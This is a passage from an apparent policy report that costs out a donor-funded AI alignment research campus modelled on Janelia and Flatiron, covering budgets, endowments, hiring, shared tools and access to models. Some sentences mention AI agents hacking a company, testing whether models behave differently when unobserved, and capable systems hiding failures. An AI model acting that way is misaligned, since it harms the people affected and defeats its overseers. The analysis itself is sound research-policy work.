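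The Simons Foundation had also spent $659 million on land, buildings and equipment by the end of 2024, according to its *Form 990-PF*, the yearly tax return of an American private foundation. This figure covers the whole foundation, and the return doesn't show how much of the property Flatiron uses.

### What the campuses cost to run

HHMI's accounts combine spending on Janelia and on HHMI's university investigators under "medical research", so the figures for Janelia's running costs come from other documents. The table gives each published figure in 2026 dollars, based on price rises of about 55% since 2009, 35% since 2017, 30% since 2019 and 5% since 2024.

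| Campus | Yearly cost as published | Staff | In 2026 dollars | Per person, 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janelia, 2009 | $80 million | 300 employees | $124 million | $413,000 |
| Janelia, about 2019 | $130 million | 600 employees | $169 million | $282,000 |
| Flatiron, 2017 plan | $80 million | 200 professionals | $108 million | $540,000 |
| Flatiron, 2024 | $82.4 million | About 250 scientists | $87 million | $346,000 |

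Virginia Living reported in 2009 that Janelia had 300 employees and hoped to double that in three years. Its cost per person was high because HHMI was already running a campus built for many more people. Ten years later the staff had doubled, while the budget had grown by only about a third after inflation. A new alignment campus would probably also have a high cost per person in its early years, so a donor who judged it by cost per researcher in its third year would underestimate its eventual value for money.

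The $130 million in Janelia's undated leaflet is consistent with Rubin and O'Shea's figure of just under 15% of HHMI's operating budget. HHMI spent $1.05 billion in the year to August 2025, so if that share has not changed much, Janelia now costs around $160 million a year.

Janelia's cost can also be roughly compared with that of HHMI's university labs. HHMI spent $847 million on medical research that year, $157 million of it on Janelia, which leaves $690 million for university labs. According to Impala's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, which reproduces HHMI's tax filing, HHMI had more than 265 investigators at universities and 31 Freeman Hrabowski Scholars. That is about $2.3 million each. Janelia's 27 group leaders, 16 senior group leaders and eight scholars cost about $3.1 million each, though this also pays for the project teams and shared facilities. At these rates, Janelia's budget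 could fund nearly 70 university labs, a little more than the 60 HHMI considered in 2001.

In 2017, the Simons Foundation planned for the Flatiron Institute to have more than 200 professionals and a budget of $80 million (*Governor Cuomo to Keynote Dedication of New Flatiron Institute September 6*). The foundation reported direct expenses of $82.4 million for Flatiron in 2024, about a fifth less than planned after inflation, even though the institute had one more center than planned.

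But $82.4 million is probably too low. The foundation's four largest activities of this kind cost about $125 million in total, and it spent $210 million on operations of all kinds. Some of the other $85 million went on choosing and managing grants, but some may have paid for lawyers, accountants and buildings that Flatiron also uses, which an independent campus would have to pay for itself. The $210 million also leaves out depreciation, the yearly loss in value of buildings and equipment, which was $33 million for the whole foundation.

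### A budget for 60 people and for 250

The budget below assumes that half the staff are researchers, 30% are engineers and 20% are support staff. It uses published prices from the two campuses and the hubs where those prices are available.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | 60 people | 250 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | $250,000 each, plus benefits | $10.1 million | $41.9 million |
| Engineers | $200,000 each, plus benefits | $4.8 million | $20.1 million |
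| Support staff | $100,000 each, plus benefits | $1.6 million | $6.7 million |
| Office space | $55,000 per person | $3.3 million | $13.8 million |
| Computing | $180,000 per researcher | $5.4 million | $22.5 million |
| Travel, events and the rest | $25,000 per person | $1.5 million | $6.2 million |
| Total | | $26.7 million | $111.2 million |

The researchers' pay is at the bottom of Flatiron's range for senior research scientists, and the engineers' pay is near the top of its ordinary range. Benefits add 34% to pay, based on the $27.1 million the Simons Foundation spent on benefits in 2024 for $79.6 million of pay. HHMI's benefits come to about 25% of pay, and that rate would save the smaller campus about $1.1 million a year.

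The office space figure is the foundation's $27.4 million cost of occupying its buildings, divided by about 500 employees. It reflects Manhattan prices and may include space that outsiders use. The computing figure is taken from the Astra Fellowship's research budget, which comes to $180,000 a year per fellow. The support salaries and the last line are guesses, but doubling the last line would add about 6% to the total.

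The larger campus would cost $111 million, compared with about $87 million for Flatiron, which has a similar number of scientists. The gap is reasonable because Flatiron employs many fellows at $95,000, while the budget here includes none. If ten of the smaller campus's 30 researchers were fellows at that salary, it would save about $2.1 million a year.

Both campuses cost about $445,000 per person in this budget, but the smaller one's real cost per person would be higher. A campus of 60 needs a director, a lawyer, an accountant and somebody in charge of computer security, just as a campus of 250 does. Janelia's cost per person was also higher when it was half full.

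### Which line decides the total

Pay and benefits make up 62% of the budget, computing 20% and office space 12%, so rent is a poor place to look for savings. Moving to a town where space cost half as much would save the smaller campus $1.7 million a year, about the cost of five of its researchers.

The two lines that could wreck the budget are salaries and computing.

| Change to the budget | 60 people | 250 people |
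|---|---|---|
| None | $26.7 million | $111.2 million |
| Researchers and engineers earn $500,000 | $39.6 million | $164.9 million |
| Researchers and engineers earn $1 million | $63.6 million | $264.9 million |
| Five times as much computing | $48.3 million | $201.2 million |
| $500,000 salaries and five times as much computing | $61.2 million | $254.9 million |

These totals keep the cost of benefits unchanged, since health insurance costs the same for someone paid $500,000. Pension contributions would rise, so the true totals would be a little higher.

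The $500,000 is a guess at what it would take to match an AI company's salary without its shares, and the $1 million adds something for the shares. Neither is a market average. Pay varies widely between people, and the value of a private company's shares is hard to know until somebody buys them. A donor would do better to ask the ten people it most wants to hire what they earn now, and budget from that. Every extra $100,000 for each researcher and engineer adds $4.8 million a year to the cost of the smaller campus and $20 million to that of the larger.

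The campuses already pay a few people at this level. In 2024 Flatiron paid $763,000 to Leslie Greengard, who runs its mathematics center, $748,000 to Julianne Dalcanton, who runs the astrophysics center, and $640,000 to Ian Fisk of the computing core. ProPublica's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute* lists $644,000 for Nelson Spruston, Janelia's executive director. Fisk's pay is encouraging for anyone who wants a campus to value engineers. But these are the people in charge, and a campus competing with AI companies might have to offer as much to people who manage no one.

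Under American tax law, a foundation can owe a special tax on pay above $1 million. The Simons Foundation's tax return shows that it did not owe this tax in 2024. A campus that tried to match the highest offers from companies could owe the tax on top of the salaries.

Janelia and Flatiron pay more than most of the universities they recruit against, but an alignment campus would compete partly with companies that pay more than it would. It would therefore need people willing to accept less money in exchange for choosing their own questions or publishing freely. Many alignment researchers probably would, but the budget at $250,000 works only if enough of the good ones do.

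Computing costs are harder to predict because they depend on the research. GPU rental prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract, but at a round figure of $3 an hour, running one GPU for all 8,760 hours of the year costs $26,280. The $180,000 in the budget would give each researcher about seven GPUs around the clock, which is plenty for many studies of small models but would not go far in training large ones.

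A shared cluster of 1,000 GPUs would cost the smaller campus $26.3 million a year at $3 per GPU-hour, as much as the rest of its budget. At $2 it would cost $17.5 million, and at $5 almost $44 million. Savings on rent or benefits could not offset a difference that large. Computing overtakes pay as the largest expense once it passes about $550,000 per researcher, roughly three times what Astra provides.

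Computing is also the easiest expense to cut. A campus can run fewer experiments next year without firing anyone, but it has to pay salaries for as long as the appointments last. For a donor who is unsure about future income, a campus with a large computing budget and modest salaries is therefore safer than the reverse, even if the totals are equal.

### How this compares with giving to AI safety

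Outsiders can look up individual grants to AI safety more easily than a yearly total. A foundation's tax return, such as the Simons Foundation's, lists each grant by recipient and purpose but has no heading for AI safety, so anyone estimating the total has to decide whether to count a course on AI policy or a university grant for making models more reliable. Counting government money and the companies' own safety teams is a much larger question, and an estimate that includes them doesn't measure philanthropy.

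Grant totals also depend on whether they count grants when promised or when paid. In 2024 the Simons Foundation recorded $107 million of grants in its accounts but paid out $272 million in cash, mostly to meet promises from earlier years. A field where a few large donors make grants for several years at a time will have the same problem, so a total for 2025 or 2026 is of little use unless readers know whether it counts promises or payments.

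The grants to the hubs allow a firmer comparison. Coefficient Giving's grants for Constellation, LISA and FAR.AI's grant program add up to about $21.6 million over several years, less than the smaller campus would cost in one year. That sum includes only some of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants and none from other donors, so it understates total AI safety philanthropy.

If donors gave $100 million a year to AI safety, the 60-person campus would use 27% of that, and the 250-person campus would cost more than the whole amount. At $200 million the shares would be 13% and 56%, and at $500 million they would be 5% and 22%. These totals are round numbers for comparison, not estimates of what donors give.

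Janelia's budget was about half a percent of HHMI's endowment when it opened, and still is, so HHMI could build the campus without cutting its investigators. A campus that took a quarter of the money in its field would either force other organizations to close or need a new donor, and a new donor would be much better. The most likely new donors may be people who made their money from AI companies. They could afford it, but critics who worry about the companies' influence on the hubs would worry more about a campus owned by one of the companies' founders.

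### What it takes to make a campus permanent

A donor can promise a budget every year, or give an endowment large enough for its investments to fund the campus forever. A campus that spends 5% of its endowment each year needs an endowment of 20 times its annual budget, so a $50 million budget requires $1 billion. The 60-person campus would need about $530 million, and the 250-person campus $2.2 billion. With $500,000 salaries and five times the computing, those figures rise to $1.2 billion and $5.1 billion.

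The 5% figure comes from tax law, which requires American private foundations to spend at least that share of their investments each year, with some adjustments. For the Simons Foundation in 2024, that came to $201 million on investments of about $4 billion. An endowment may not be able to sustain spending at that rate.

Whether it survives depends on how fast the investments grow and how fast the campus's costs grow. If the investments return *r* a year and costs rise by *g* a year, the endowment has to be

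*E* = *B* / (*r* − *g*),

where *B* is the budget at the end of the first year. With an 8% return and costs rising 3%, *r* − *g* is 5%, which gives the multiple of 20. If salaries push the costs up by 5% a year instead, *r* − *g* falls to 3% and a $50 million budget needs almost $1.7 billion. An alignment campus is unusually exposed to this because it hires from one of the fastest-moving labor markets there is.

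HHMI is legally a medical research organization, not a private foundation, and it says it manages its money to support its programs in perpetuity. It spends less than 5% of its assets. Its spending of $1.05 billion was 3.8% of its net assets in August 2025, so its assets were about 26 times its spending. At that ratio, the 60-person campus would need an endowment of $700 million and the 250-person campus $2.9 billion.

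The Simons Foundation, by contrast, paid out $506 million in 2024, counting operations, grants and equipment. That was 12.6% of its investments and two and a half times the legal minimum, and it received no new gifts that year. To sustain that spending indefinitely at 5% a year, it would need about $10 billion, and it had $4.5 billion in assets. It may expect more money, or it may plan to cut its grants. Flatiron alone would need an endowment of about $1.6 billion at 5%, so the foundation could fund the institute permanently if it gave up much of its other spending. Flatiron's scientists have posts with no end date, but their security depends on whether the foundation makes that choice.

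A campus with an end date costs much less than a permanent one. If investment returns exceed cost growth by five percentage points, spending $50 million a year in first-year dollars requires about $520 million at the start for 15 years, or about $390 million for ten. For 15 years, the 60-person campus would need about $280 million at the start and the 250-person campus about $1.2 billion.

The donor would also have to give that money to a separate body or commit it by contract. HHMI had $27.6 billion and a 15-year plan for Janelia's scientists, but it closed their research areas early even though it had not run short of money.

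## Which parts of the design an alignment campus could copy

In July 2026 the funder Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit in Berkeley. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). Resolution hires its own researchers and engineers, pays for their computing and wants many of them in one place. But it isn't a donor-run campus in the full sense, because Coefficient Giving doesn't own it or employ its staff.

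### Who has proposed what

Resolution started in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's body for testing AI models. He brought colleagues from its alignment team and joined forces with Timaeus, a small nonprofit whose head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics. Resolution set out to raise $100 million to $150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant has a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. A 60-person campus would spend the full $160 million in about six years, or in less than three with $500,000 salaries and five times the computing.

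Two other new institutes look more like places for mathematicians to meet. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff. They want to define safety mathematically and then design systems that meet the definition, as cryptographers did for encryption. Researchers will form working groups, with a steady flow of visitors. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, led by the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman, has an initial $10 million. It will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the Bay Area for a semester, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*.

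Some nonprofits had been running their own research for years. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that the center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has a reputation for unusually theoretical work. Redwood Research, which started Constellation, runs experiments. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Redwood's chief scientist had just helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

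Older and larger proposals mostly failed. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, from 2022, asked for hundreds to thousands of staff and as much computing as the top AI companies had. Nobody seems to have funded it. In 2024 Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the LessWrong forum, published *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”*, which proposed a successor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Lightcone already had a campus in Berkeley. One person replied that Lightcone should start by asking people for a small share of their time, because few would change jobs or cities for something unknown. No permanent institute seems to have followed.

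Other proposals needed a government. The Tony Blair Institute wanted a British national laboratory called AI Sentinel, which would research and test safe AI and advise regulators. The body now called AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, does part of that job. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues for a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory like the European physics center, but concedes that nobody has written a detailed plan for one.

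The institutes that got money in 2026 all had well-known researchers in charge from the start, while many of the failures began with a building or an organization chart. But a good plan from 2022 might have succeeded four years later, because much more money was available by then. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

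### Small teams with a common subject

Janelia's labs could be tiny because people nearby had the skills they lacked and wanted the results. Resolution expects its teams to get the same kind of help from their neighbors. A few research directors will choose their own subjects and staff and report to Irving, though Resolution has not announced a limit on team size.

In the case for an alignment campus, the main example of how the groups would help each other is Irving's and Murfet's own work. Irving studies scalable oversight, ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them. A mathematician may be able to prove that honesty wins when both sides play perfectly, but the proof is useful only if training produces systems that play that way. Murfet works on singular learning theory, a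 branch of mathematics that describes which solutions a neural network settles on as it trains. It might reveal whether training produces such systems.

Resolution argues that if separate organizations swap ideas every six months, they will get very few rounds before superintelligence arrives. In three years they would get six, while teams that meet every week would get about 150. This arithmetic supports a shared office as much as a shared employer. So far, the only evidence that the subjects fit together is the founders' experience.

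Janelia's neuroscientists also agreed on basics such as what a nerve cell was. Coefficient Giving warns new founders that experts on AI safety disagree about fundamental assumptions. A team that thinks today's language models will grow into superintelligence and a team that expects something quite different may have no use for each other's results, even if they work side by side. Resolution deals with this by hiring people who share its preference for theory. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* instead recommends a focus broad enough for the field to keep a variety of approaches.

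### Internal money and fixed terms

Rubin wanted internal money because government grants were slow and cautious. That reason applies much less to an alignment researcher whom Coefficient Giving favors, since it approved Resolution's grant six weeks after the first conversation and Tsimerman's after 12 days. Short grants are still a problem, because two years of funding is enough for an experiment, but an engineer who leaves a permanent job wants more.

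Janelia's ban on outside grants would be a mistake for anyone without an endowment. Resolution has one funder for now and wants several, which is safer for an organization that doesn't know how much money it will have in 2030. More donors may appear. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised $1 billion of grants within a year, though mainly for health research and for reducing AI's harm to jobs and mental health (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of safety money depended on AI companies going public, and Anthropic did so in November.

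Fixed terms suit alignment worse than any of Janelia's other rules. Janelia had many applicants for each post, so pushing people out made room for others who were just as good. In alignment, by contrast, *Sixteen schemes for AI safety* calls hiring the top problem for most organizations, and Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A group leader who had to leave after ten years would probably go to a company. Reviewers would also have trouble deciding who should stay, because the aim is to avoid a catastrophe, an outcome Coefficient Giving calls "nearly impossible to measure".

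Short posts make more sense early in a career. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and it acknowledges that this could leave them with fewer opportunities. It would like others to create postdoc-style posts for young researchers with their own ideas. Flatiron's fellowships are close to this, and a campus with enough senior staff to mentor people could copy them almost unchanged.

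The difficulty of hiring is also the best objection to building a campus. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025) writes that funders don't receive promising applications for most of the work they would like to support. A new campus would compete for the few people who can lead a team, and Resolution accepts that it may add to the shortage. Engineers are easier to find, since a good programmer from another industry can be useful without having led alignment research.

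### Shared engineers: TransformerLens and Inspect

Shared engineers were useful at Flatiron because many scientists needed the same code and the institute paid people to maintain it for years. Alignment researchers also rely on shared code, but two of their best-known tools began without a campus.

TransformerLens is a Python library for looking inside language models. Neel Nanda released it in 2022, after leaving Anthropic, where he had used a similar internal tool. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers that each change them. TransformerLens lets a researcher read or replace the numbers at any point while the model runs.

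Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs it on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the numbers that one layer produces for the landmark. She then runs the Colosseum sentence again and replaces the original numbers with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the numbers at that layer encode which landmark it is. She can repeat this for every layer to find out where the model keeps the information and where it uses it.

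Each family of models arranges its parts differently, and TransformerLens converts them all to one layout. This makes the library convenient, but it also means the library goes out of date quickly, because somebody has to write and check a new conversion whenever a company releases a family with a new kind of layer. Version 3 reduces this work by wrapping a model's original code, as David Bau's group at Northeastern University had already done with a rival library, nnsight. Nanda has handed maintenance to others, and no institution seems to employ a permanent team for it.

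AISI released Inspect, its framework for testing models, to the public in May 2024. The British government pays the staff who develop it. A test in Inspect consists of a set of questions or tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model should attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. To find out whether a model can repair faulty programs, for example, a researcher supplies 100 broken programs, a solver that lets the model run code and try again, and a scorer that runs each repaired program. She can then give the same test to another model by changing the model name.

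Inspect goes out of date more slowly than TransformerLens because it sends text to a model and reads the reply, so it doesn't depend on how the model works inside. The tests themselves stop being useful once every strong model passes them, which can happen fast. *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| | TransformerLens | Inspect | FINUFFT |
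|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | One researcher | A government institute | Two Flatiron scientists |
| Who pays for upkeep | No standing team | The British government | The Simons Foundation |
| What makes it out of date | New kinds of model | Tests that become too easy | New computers and programming languages |
| Works on companies' unreleased models | Only inside the company | Only with the company's permission | Not relevant |

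Neither tool needed a campus to exist, but a campus could help by maintaining TransformerLens, as Flatiron did for TRIQS and ITensor by hiring their developers. Three engineers on $200,000 each would cost about $800,000 a year with benefits, which is half a percent of Resolution's grant. Resolution plans to give part of a small budget to shared tools it depends on. That helps, but a maintainer on a yearly grant is still worse off than Barbone and Lu at Flatiron.

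### Project teams when the subject keeps changing

Janelia's project teams studied things that stay the same. Calcium enters a firing nerve cell the same way it always has, so every improvement to GCaMP was useful, and biologists can still use a fly map long after FlyEM finishes it. A team that spent two years mapping one language model as thoroughly as the hemibrain would probably finish after the model's developer had replaced it. The map might still reveal something general about such models, as the worm's wiring did about nervous systems, but the team couldn't count on that.

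An alignment campus would be safer copying GENIE's routine for testing hundreds of proteins than trying to make an equivalent of the proteins themselves. A permanent team could run the same tests on each new model, such as checking whether it behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching. The results would go out of date, but the team could reuse its equipment and experience, as Janelia did when it moved from mapping the hemibrain to mapping the male fly.

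An alignment campus could also study something that doesn't change. IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* proposes mapping the brain circuits that steer animals' learning, in the hope of learning how to design better rewards for AI systems. FlyEM's methods suit this work well. The weak point is applying the results to AI, because a circuit that makes an animal care for its young may have no useful counterpart in a language model.

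### A site of its own

HHMI wanted to get away from academic habits, but the habits of AI companies are a bigger risk for alignment researchers. Resolution thinks most safety research at these companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that people who join with other ideas get drawn into urgent work on current products. Its answer is to be a separate employer in Berkeley, a short trip from the companies, though some staff will work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

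A few people have tried or proposed isolated sites more like Janelia's. Cavendish Labs announced an institute in Vermont for AI safety and pandemic prevention, where researchers would live together, and cited the low cost of living and the location a few hours from Boston or New York. *Sixteen schemes for AI safety* suggests buying a cheap university campus for a "University of AI Safety", although its author has never done technical safety research and warns that some of the ideas are harebrained. Cheap land matters little when most of the budget goes on pay and computing, and a remote site would make it harder to hire people who also have offers in San Francisco.

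A donor would not need to build anything either. Lightcone's Berkeley campus, Lighthaven, is a former inn with 30,000 square feet, about as much space as the LMB's laboratories had in its best years. According to *Lighthaven DC*, a philanthropist holds the campus's mortgage, and Lightcone rents out offices, event space and rooms.

### Access to the strongest models

Rubin promised that Janelia would "eliminate all of the excuses for not doing science", according to Physics Today's *New Hughes Center a Biological Reflection of the Old Bell Labs* (2004). An alignment campus couldn't promise that, because while HHMI could breed as many flies as it wanted, companies own the strongest AI models and decide who may study them and how closely.

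In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the grant program that AISI ran. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said that the leading companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large-scale computing, and that independent research is essential because outsiders can follow ideas that don't fit one company's plans. The Alignment Project typically gave each project £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar program is unlikely in 2026. Irving and his colleagues moved from running those grants to employing researchers themselves.

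A campus could spread the cost of security more easily than scattered grant holders could. Resolution expects that companies will keep some of their best models back for long periods and share them only with outsiders who have invested heavily in security. Guards, locked-down computers and security staff cost much the same for one team as for ten. But Resolution also expects that a company may not be free to share a model, however good the campus's security, if others have a say in who gets access.

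A donor can negotiate access to AI companies' tools for its scientists. The Simons Foundation's program with Anthropic and OpenAI gives researchers the foundation supports, including those in basic science outside mathematics, access to both companies' tools and to computing, according to NDTV. Access to a company's products is enough to test how a model behaves, but not to look inside it, as researchers do with TransformerLens, or to study how it changed during training.

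High security would also conflict with other parts of the design. Janelia fills its guest house with visitors, and RESI wants an open institute that exchanges people and ideas with the companies. A laboratory that holds an unreleased model would have to keep many of those people out. Resolution doesn't know yet whether security rules will let it share its own automation software with other nonprofits. A campus could keep the secret work in one locked area and leave the rest open, but that would split its staff into two groups.

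Resolution plans to use its computing for small and medium experiments, with "no large training runs", which is realistic given its budget. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that 29 new private AI laboratories raised $23 billion over two years, more than 140 times Resolution's grant. A campus could do a great deal with open models, which anyone can download, but its findings might not hold for stronger models.

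### Fifteen-year plans and shorter forecasts

HHMI planned for 15 years because biology's hard questions would still be there at the end. Many people in AI safety doubt they have that long. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* puts the arrival of automated coders, systems that could replace an AI company's programmers, around 2028 to 2030. Resolution plans for the next two to three years. Zvi thinks AI systems far better than people at research could arrive within a year if current trends continue, but says they also might not.

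Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, if it arrives this century. The panel's definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An automated coder could arrive 20 years earlier without contradicting this forecast.

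The two campuses' own histories show how much the choice of forecast matters. If a donor decided on a campus in 2027 and everything took as long as it did the first time, the dates would be:

| Event | Original date | Years after the idea | Same interval from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatiron's first center opens | 2013 | 1 | 2028 |
| FINUFFT paper | 2018 | 6 | 2033 |
| Janelia opens | 2006 | 5 | 2032 |
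| GCaMP6 | 2013 | 12 | 2039 |
| Hemibrain | 2020 | 19 | 2046 |

If the short forecasts are right, a campus built like Janelia would open after AI had taken over the programming, but the long forecasts would leave it time for projects that take as long as GCaMP6 and the hemibrain did. A donor who rents offices and hires existing teams, as Resolution has, can start within months, so the first few years of Janelia's schedule are the easiest to avoid.

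Coefficient Giving hedges against uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive. One of its teams plans only for arrival within a few years, while the others work across a range of dates. An alignment campus could hedge in a similar way by separating its commitments to staff from its commitments to research subjects. When HHMI closed two research areas early, many scientists lost their posts. A campus could, for example, employ engineers for ten years and review its choice of research questions every two. Engineers can usually change subjects because much of their skill lies in running experiments and keeping code reliable, but a mathematician who has spent a career on one theory would find it harder.

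### If AI agents do the research

Another objection, based on the shortest forecasts, is that a donor might spend years assembling engineers for work that AI agents will soon do. Resolution takes this objection seriously. It expects most of its impact to come from automation, so it wants a large computing budget. It says that coding agents have improved so quickly since late 2025 that they can now run experiments, and that the strongest models have begun to do real mathematics, such as settling a long-standing conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points.

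It doesn't think agents can choose which theorems to prove or which experiments to run as well as the best people can, so it plans to have researchers with good judgment direct many agents, and to check the agents' work by both proof and experiment. Suppose agents produce 100 claims, of which ten are true, and each check passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. After the first check, nine true and 18 false claims remain, so two-thirds are wrong. After the second, about eight true and four false claims remain, so about two-thirds are right. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If the proof and the experiment rest on the same wrong assumption, the second check removes far fewer false claims.

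Resolution admits that it isn't confident automation will work in time, and cites *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues. Anthropic is more optimistic. In August 2026 it published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, whose title makes a large claim on behalf of systems the company sells. Even if the claim is true, someone has to notice a failure before anyone can mitigate it, and alignment researchers worry most about failures that a capable system would hide.

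Automation would change which of Janelia's rules are worth copying. A cap on the number of people in a lab would mean little if each of them directed 50 agents, so a campus that wanted to keep its teams small would have to limit computing instead. Directing agents would also return researchers to the kind of management work that Janelia's group leaders gave up to get back to the bench. Engineers would spend more of their time checking the agents' code.

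The companies would also pull further ahead, because they can run better agents sooner and in larger numbers. Resolution's founders considered joining one of these companies and decided against it. They write that if they find only evidence that alignment is too hard, "it is easier to be loud from the outside."
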